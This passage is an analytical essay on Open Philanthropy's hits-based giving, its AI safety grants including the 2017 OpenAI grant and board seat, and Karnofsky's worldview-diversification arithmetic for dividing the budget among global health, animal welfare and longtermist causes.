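In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organizations, and it edited the 2016 post to match. Outsiders therefore lost some of the information they needed to judge the problem themselves.

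### What he relied on instead

Karnofsky relied mainly on people who knew a subject very well. If an exciting project has no funding, other funders may have had good reasons to turn it down, and only someone who knows the field can tell. Open Philanthropy therefore chose a few causes, hired specialists for them, and expected those specialists to build close relationships with the best-informed people in their fields.

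He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought a compromise among many people would be defensible but rarely extraordinary. He and Cari Tuna formally approved every grant, but in the long run he wanted specialists to decide. Lewis Bollard, for example, would determine the farm animal welfare grants. He applied the same idea to grantees and preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions. To judge the stakes, staff would ask how much good a project could do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided.

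Karnofsky knew that this could look like arrogance, and might sometimes be. He thought an arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions, and may decide that the ends justify the means. A good hits-based funder can be excited about an idea while admitting doubts, works hard to understand the case against it, and sticks to honesty and everyday ethics. These are good standards of conduct, and outsiders can check some of them, but a funder could meet them all and still be bad at picking grants.

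### Building a field of AI safety

Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research competition in 2015, but its main AI grants began in 2016. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky listed $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley. The aim was to create more places in universities where people could do technical safety research. Open Philanthropy also gave $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

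The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012, received $500,000. It was one of the existing organizations that could use money right away. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017. General support lets the grantee decide how to spend the money, which fits Karnofsky's preference for attaching few conditions to grants.

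In a long interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky described the strategy as field building. He thought that nobody could make detailed plans for a technology that might be 20 years away, but that if it came, the world would be much better off with hundreds or thousands of people who had spent their careers thinking about what might go wrong. He wanted some of them to study political questions, such as what would happen if one country suddenly gained a large lead. In 2019 Open Philanthropy helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to do this kind of work.

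### The OpenAI grant

The best-known AI grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory building the technology. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response.

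The staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. They believed that the leading AI laboratories would shape what safety researchers could do, how seriously others took them, and what governments heard when the technology was close. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

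The staff also explained why the grant was so much larger than their others in AI. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, they thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so they preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on one line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors and would not depend on Open Philanthropy.

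Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they had earlier disagreed with OpenAI on one point. At its launch OpenAI had emphasized distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 the staff knew of no clear disagreements, but they expected that new ones might appear. They did not discuss whether their money and endorsement could speed up a race to build dangerous AI, which is surprising given Karnofsky's rule about considering the worst plausible case.

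Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI, the grantee. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Staff had relied largely on their technical advisors, including these two, to judge which laboratories mattered most, though they also consulted safety groups and other AI laboratories. Five months later, under the new policy, Open Philanthropy would not have published the personal ties.

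The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He noted that $30 million was only 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have, though by his count it was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, he argued, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. If the sum did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organization that he thought increased the danger from AI. Some readers replied that OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of talent and did not need anyone's approval. One pointed out that donors had pledged OpenAI a billion dollars but had not necessarily paid it.

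Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later defended it in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, and that it would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019. He therefore doubted that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped it had slowed it down. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about money, but it doesn't settle Hoffman's other point, because OpenAI is more likely to have valued the endorsement if it had less need for the money. Moskovitz did say, however, that it was normal to offer a major early backer a board seat.

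Karnofsky defended the grant too, while he was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel titled *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He guessed that another company would otherwise have taken its place and cared less about the risks. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because so much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

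The effect of that participation is hard to determine. According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz added that legal limits might prevent him from saying more, and that it is difficult to show what any one director changed.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, joined the board the same year. In November 2023, she and three other directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

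Karnofsky has since become less enthusiastic about unusual ways of governing AI companies. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said he had once been "kind of desperate" for something solid to support, and that these arrangements had seemed hard to undo. He now puts more weight on the chance that they go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, though he still considers them worth trying.

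Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, when it reviewed the grant, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Its judgment on the first question was excellent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) valued the OpenAI foundation's stake in the company at roughly $130 billion, more than 4,000 times the grant. Moskovitz, who is not a neutral witness, gives an account that is too general to answer the second question.

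### Telling a good bet from a bad one

Even a long record of failure is weak evidence that a hits-based funder chooses grants badly. If one funder's grants each have a 10% chance of success and another's each have a 5% chance, the better funder has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9^20) and the worse one has a 36% chance (0.95^20). Twenty straight failures are therefore only about three times as likely from the worse funder.

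Peter Wildeford, a researcher then named Peter Hurford, proposed a way around this in 2016, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* He worried that without good selection, hits-based giving would amount to giving at random, and the average project might do less good than the best global poverty charities. One of his ideas was to take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by everything they had spent. This would deal with survivorship bias, because the spending would include money that went to failures. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, he would be "pretty convinced".

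Wildeford offered $1,500 for the work and later raised the offer to $2,000. By March 2017 he had a volunteer and a more detailed plan, in which he and a colleague would rank 40 grants without knowing which foundation had made them. In August he reported that the project was not feasible in that form. Most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records usually began after 2000. Open Philanthropy itself had planned to publish an updated summary of philanthropy's past successes by the end of 2016, but it missed that date too.

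AI safety grants are especially hard to evaluate because success would mean that a catastrophe did not happen. In early 2017, Karnofsky could not point to any tangible impact from them. A year later he told Wiblin that philanthropy generally needs 5 to 20 years to show results, and that for AI he had to rely on intermediate signs, such as more people doing safety research. That is a weak test for a funder who pays people to do safety research, because it shows that the money created jobs but not that the research reduces the risk.

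In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that five years earlier, many of the things people had been excited to do about AI risk, beyond raising awareness, "were not really amounting to much", and it was often unclear whether they helped or hurt. He thought the situation had since changed completely, and he listed 39 projects he wanted to see, many with results that researchers could check. The field that Open Philanthropy paid to build may have contributed to this change. But part of it came from AI itself, since researchers can now run experiments on capable models that did not exist in 2016.

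Karnofsky also said that anyone trying to improve the very long-run future through AI should put the odds of helping rather than harming only slightly above even. This is a serious problem for the method. In his 2016 example, a grant at worst does nothing. If the risky grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 9% chance of causing 5,000, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 50, and a small error in either probability could make it negative. For projects with more modest aims over a few decades, he thought odds of around 60 to 40 were more reasonable.

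### The rewritten version

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has replaced the 2016 post with a shorter one, *Hits-Based Giving*. It keeps the example of the 500 deaths, the three arguments and the preference for letting specialists decide, but it is more cautious. The staff now suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and consider this a practical reason to favor safer grants. They still don't require strong evidence, but they try to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and they don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like.

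The new version leaves out the passages on conflicts of interest and on not being able to justify every grant in writing. The first omission doesn't show that the practice has changed, but readers can no longer learn from this version how the staff handle a proposal from a friend.

Coefficient Giving now names three successes of its own. It funded David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped win him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was the first major funder of the movement to make American cities allow more housing. It also paid for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. The staff also admit disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives and a campaign for pandemic funding that mostly failed.

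None of the three successes is an AI safety grant, although Karnofsky gave AI more senior staff time than any other cause in 2016. That doesn't mean the staff consider the AI grants failures, because catastrophes that did not happen can't be counted in the way that companies' promises about eggs can.

The most useful addition is that staff now forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later. If they give 100 grants a 10% chance each, about ten should succeed, and if only two do, staff have been too optimistic. This works when someone can observe within a few years whether a goal was met. It would have helped much less with the OpenAI grant, which staff planned to judge partly by whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of AI.

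## Dividing the budget among worldviews

Karnofsky could compare two malaria grants by estimating how many deaths each would prevent, but he had no such measure for dividing a budget among malaria, farm animals and AI. *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, published that December, explains how he handled this problem.

Karnofsky's clearest example compared bed nets with cage-free egg campaigns. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the egg campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky assumed that each hen's life was 25% better for two years, which he counted as half a year of life. A dollar therefore bought about 100 hen-years, and $100 bought about 10,000.

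If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the bed nets. If the human year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns still do about 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none. The two do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to be near that figure.

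Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morals or method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Worldview diversification meant putting significant resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible.

### The case for spreading the money

A funder who cares only about expected value has good reason not to diversify among worldviews. If one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as the others if it were correct, even a 1% chance that it is correct makes it the best choice. Investors diversify partly because bankruptcy is a disaster for them, but a funder suffers no special penalty for doing no good.

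Karnofsky's approach to dividing the budget depended on diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he thought tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities. He guessed that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard sum does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Suppose also that putting ten such sums into one worldview does only twice as much good as putting in one. A funder with ten sums gets 5 + 9 = 14 units by spreading them evenly and 5 × 2 = 10 units by putting them all into the best worldview. If the best worldview is *k* times as good as each of the others, spreading yields *k* + 9 units and concentrating yields 2*k*, so concentrating does more good when *k* is more than 9.

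An uneven split does better than either. If the same rule about returns held at every scale, the ideal split in the example would give the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to fund several worldviews, but not to fund them equally.

In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky also considered what happens if the estimates are wrong. Suppose one unknown worldview of the ten is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating it yields about 208. But almost all of this advantage still comes from diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, concentrating would yield about 1,040 units on average, slightly more than spreading.

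Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument works only if the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. The hen figures suggest that they are not, since even a 1% chance that hens count equally makes the campaigns 100 times as good as bed nets. He replied that such a calculation couldn't capture all of his uncertainty. He thought more careful thinking might make any of several worldviews look best, so he treated them as roughly similar. The arithmetic can't justify this approach, which he admitted he found hard to model formally.

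His second argument did not require comparing worldviews. He imagined people with permanently different values making an agreement before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up with far more money than the rest would fund each person's favorite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rule, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have gained, while the other causes would gain far more than their supporters could have achieved alone. He suggested that such people might also agree to favor neglected causes. That would weaken the case for global health, which already receives billions of dollars from governments and other foundations.

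Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for working on many causes. Staff who already know several causes can expand one quickly if the funder changes its mind, and they can advise donors who hold different worldviews. A funder can also judge its own choices better, since if ten very different long shots all fail, it has some evidence that it is choosing badly. Few of these reasons apply to ordinary donors, and he did not recommend diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

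Two weeks later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, he had to recommend a sum for GiveWell's top charities. He compared a gift to them with the "last dollar", meaning money that Good Ventures would save now and spend at the end. He imagined four developments, such as an urgent need for work on AI risk, that might each reveal a way to spend billions of dollars five times as well as the top charities could. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. That alone would make the last dollar worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to the charities.

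On its own, this was a reason to give the charities as little as possible. Karnofsky also thought that most of the arguments for diversification stopped applying to them after the first $10–20 million. He recommended $50 million anyway, partly because his view of the last dollar had reversed within a year and might reverse again. Changing the budget each time could move more than $100 million a year, which would make it very hard for charities to plan. He also felt that he would fall short of his moral standards if he gave almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people.

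### Separate buckets of capital

Karnofsky set out a more systematic approach in January 2018, when Open Philanthropy published *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. He proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", each with its own measure of success, and based them mainly on three worldviews:

- The longtermist worldview judges grants mainly by their effect on the long-run future of civilization.
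- The human-centric near-termist worldview counts only benefits to people, within roughly the next 50 years.
- The animal-inclusive near-termist worldview covers the same period but gives most of the fish, birds and mammals a funder could help at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

Longtermists can disagree about animals too, but he thought this would make little difference to their grants.

One reason for separate buckets is that the choice of unit can reverse an expected-value comparison. Suppose a funder thinks a hen's life is equally likely to be worth 1% of a human's or nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so one human is worth 200 hens. Measured in hens, a human is worth 100 if hens count for 1%, and an astronomical number, say a billion, if they count for nothing, so the average is about 500 million. The funder's beliefs are the same in both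 calculations, but the first favors hens and the second favors people. Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in human lives but knew of no clear principle for choosing.

He also thought it unfair to use a disputed method to settle the dispute about it. Some people ignore animals in their giving because they distrust calculations based on guessed moral weights. Anyone who uses such a calculation to decide how seriously to take their distrust is assuming they are wrong.

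In another of his examples, about rare opportunities, cage-free work does the equivalent of 5 years of human good per dollar, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one year of human life. Someone then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, or 2 years per dollar. This is 1,000 times better than the usual ways of helping people, but less than half as good as helping more hens. A funder that ranked every option on a single scale would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment, and a funder with a bucket reserved for human welfare would do so.

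Splitting the budget equally among worldviews would be simplest, but Karnofsky called this blunt and unprincipled. He wanted to give more to worldviews that staff found more plausible and to those with more at stake if they were correct. He also proposed "fairness agreements", which are deals that advocates of different worldviews would have accepted before they knew which causes offered the best opportunities. A funder can honor these deals even though nobody actually made them. For example, before anyone had studied catastrophic risks, a longtermist and a near-termist might have agreed that longtermist causes would get extra money if the risks proved high, and near-termist causes if they proved low.

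Karnofsky expected longtermist work to receive more than half of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. He also wanted policy work and scientific research to each receive at least $50 million a year over the next five years or so, largely because those programs would bring the organization useful expertise. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision about their money.

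Karnofsky had trouble explaining why straightforward charity deserved its own share. His best explanation was that he would distrust a version of himself who gave nothing to it, because costly and obviously kind acts are evidence of good motives. Other board members did not share this reasoning, but they worried about deceiving themselves if all the money went to ambitious projects.

The longtermist share is large even though Karnofsky doubted the population ethics that most strongly supports it. He intuitively felt that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that many happy people exist in the future. But he saw a chance of well over 10% that he would eventually change his mind and consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times more valuable than a count of present lives would suggest. He also thought that transformative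 AI, if his forecast was right, made this an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, and that other philanthropists largely neglected such work. Benefits to people already alive might also justify some of it.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's giving grew quickly. Its staff finished investigating more than $100 million in grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported well over $100 million for 2018, plus about $70 million for GiveWell's charities. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* and *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* each reported more than $200 million. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reported more than $400 million for 2021.

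Each cause's share of funding is harder to establish for any one year, because many grants cover several years and some are very large. For example, Good Ventures reports that the grant that launched Georgetown's CSET in January 2019 was $55 million. The labels in the grants database also overlap. According to *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public records, a grant labeled both AI and longtermism can appear in the downloaded data under longtermism alone.

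An average over several years is more useful. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) used the database to estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $260 million a year from 2017 to 2019. The published breakdown by cause also includes other donors. Subtracting the amounts the article attributes to them leaves these rough figures for Open Philanthropy alone:

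| Cause | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | Share | Expectation in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, including AI, and effective altruism | $90 million | 35% | More than 50% of all capital |
| Global health | $80 million | 31% | About 10% of all capital, for straightforward charity |
| Farm animal welfare | $32 million | 12% | A substantial but undecided share |
| U.S. policy | $32 million | 12% | At least $50 million a year |
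| Scientific research | $22 million | 8% | At least $50 million a year |

Longtermist work thus received much less than half, and global health received about three times its expected share. The comparison is not quite fair, because Karnofsky's percentages were shares of all the money Open Philanthropy would eventually give. He let GiveWell spend half of its 10% early, and it chose to do so fairly quickly, which helps explain the $75 million for its top charities in 2017.

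But the gap then widened when support for GiveWell's recommendations rose to $100 million in 2020 and $300 million in 2021, as Berger (2021) announced in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*. The 2021 sum equaled up to three-quarters of everything Open Philanthropy recommended that year, though GiveWell held some of it in reserve.

The most likely explanation is that global health charities were ready to spend the money. Those that distribute bed nets already knew how to spend another $50 million, but 80,000 Hours noted that people working on most of the other causes were still building capacity and working out what to support. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had not yet seen many opportunities to reduce AI risk.

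In June 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Berger took charge of grants in global health and wellbeing, which included farm animal welfare, and Karnofsky took charge of longtermist grants. This put the human-centric and animal-inclusive worldviews under Berger, although they still differed on how much hens matter.

Open Philanthropy was also moving away from the policy program that Karnofsky had wanted to keep for practical reasons. It turned its criminal justice work into an independent organization with $50 million in seed funding and began to wind down its work on U.S. macroeconomic policy. Karnofsky and Berger explained that they now compared these causes more directly by their returns. They had therefore adopted a common scale within near-termist giving while keeping that giving separate from longtermist work.

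Karnofsky moved his writing to Cold Takes, a blog he started in 2021. Its main series, *The Most Important Century*, used much of Open Philanthropy's research to argue that this could be the most important century in human history.

### Objections to the division

One objection is that the shares are arbitrary, since an equal split depends on how the funder counts worldviews. Karnofsky merged the human-centric and animal-inclusive versions of longtermism, so an equal split among three worldviews would give longtermism a third of the money. If he had kept them separate, an equal split among four would have given it half. He planned to reduce the arbitrariness by having staff write down their preferred shares, compare their reasons and find the median. This would make their judgments visible, but the shares would still depend on them. When Open Philanthropy modeled its 2020 support for GiveWell's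 charities, a range of amounts looked almost equally good. Staff chose a round number near the top of the range because Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and frequent critic of Open Philanthropy, argued that a fixed split is also wasteful. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), he pointed out that it implies inconsistent relative values. Suppose $100 buys one human year in either year, but 10,000 hen-years this year and only 1,000 next year. With fixed budgets, the funder in effect trades one human year for 10,000 hen-years this year and for 1,000 next year. The funder could instead move $100 from the human bucket to the animal bucket this year and move $200 back next year. Over the two years, this would buy one more human year and 8,000 more hen-years than the fixed split.

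Inconsistent exchange rates are a problem in this example even if no true rate exists, because the loan is better by the standards of both worldviews. Allowing trades would solve the problem, and Karnofsky had proposed deals between buckets five years earlier, though he had not settled on a way to identify good ones. Sempere accepted that trading could probably fix the flaw but considered it a hack that indicated deeper problems.

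Animal advocates can use Karnofsky's own numbers to make a more specific complaint. With value measured in human lives, a 10% chance that a hen counts for 1% as much as a human gives each hen an average weight of 0.1% of a human. Cage-free campaigns would then be ten times as good as bed nets, yet global health received about two and a half times as much money as farm animals. Diminishing returns alone can't explain this. If ten times the money does twice the good, an extra dollar at the higher level of funding does a fifth as much good as before, so the campaigns would still be twice as good as bed nets.

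Karnofsky replied that using hens as the unit of measurement reverses the result, and that the method may be untrustworthy. This is a reasonable defense of keeping some money for people, but it does not show how much. He could not use the simplest defense, that hens are not conscious, because he saw no evidence that could justify high confidence in it. The case for the human-centric bucket therefore depends on special obligations to people or on distrust of the calculation.

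Longtermists can similarly argue that if there is a 10% chance that preventing extinction is worth a trillion times the usual estimate, it is still worth 100 billion times as much on average, and no plausible diminishing returns could offset that. A 2020 survey of people involved in leading the effective altruism movement found that they wanted 28% of the movement's money and labor to go to AI and 9% to global poverty, compared with actual shares of around 13% and 30%, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours. Many of those surveyed worked at longtermist organizations, which may have affected the results.

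Karnofsky did not want one speculative number to control the whole budget. He also worried that a purely longtermist funder would rarely see its results, and so would struggle to learn from them. One defense of the low share of actual spending on longtermist work is that a funder can save the money until better projects appear. This defense is good if there is plenty of time, but weaker if transformative AI may arrive soon.

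### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

The current version of the argument, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing favors measurable gains, often for very poor people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that would cause extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress favors improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
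- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

Animals again have a separate place. Science, which Karnofsky had funded partly for practical reasons, is now a worldview. The new name for the longtermist worldview fits his point that people can want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of those alive today.

The order of the arguments for dividing the budget has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value and was unsure how far moral views could be compared. Coefficient Giving's staff now find the lack of a common scale the most compelling argument, because the worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. Their second argument is that diminishing returns would be a reason to diversify even if there were a common scale. They no longer include the argument based on an imagined agreement among people who don't know who will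 be rich.

The staff call their position controversial and accept that it will keep them from doing the most good by any single standard. It is a better response than the original to someone who wants all the money to go where the stakes are highest, because comparing stakes requires a common scale. But it does little to settle how large each share should be. The staff say they generally divide resources according to how credible they find each worldview, without a precise formula. The result still depends on how they count worldviews, because treating science as a separate worldview gives it a claim on the budget even if nobody's moral beliefs have changed.
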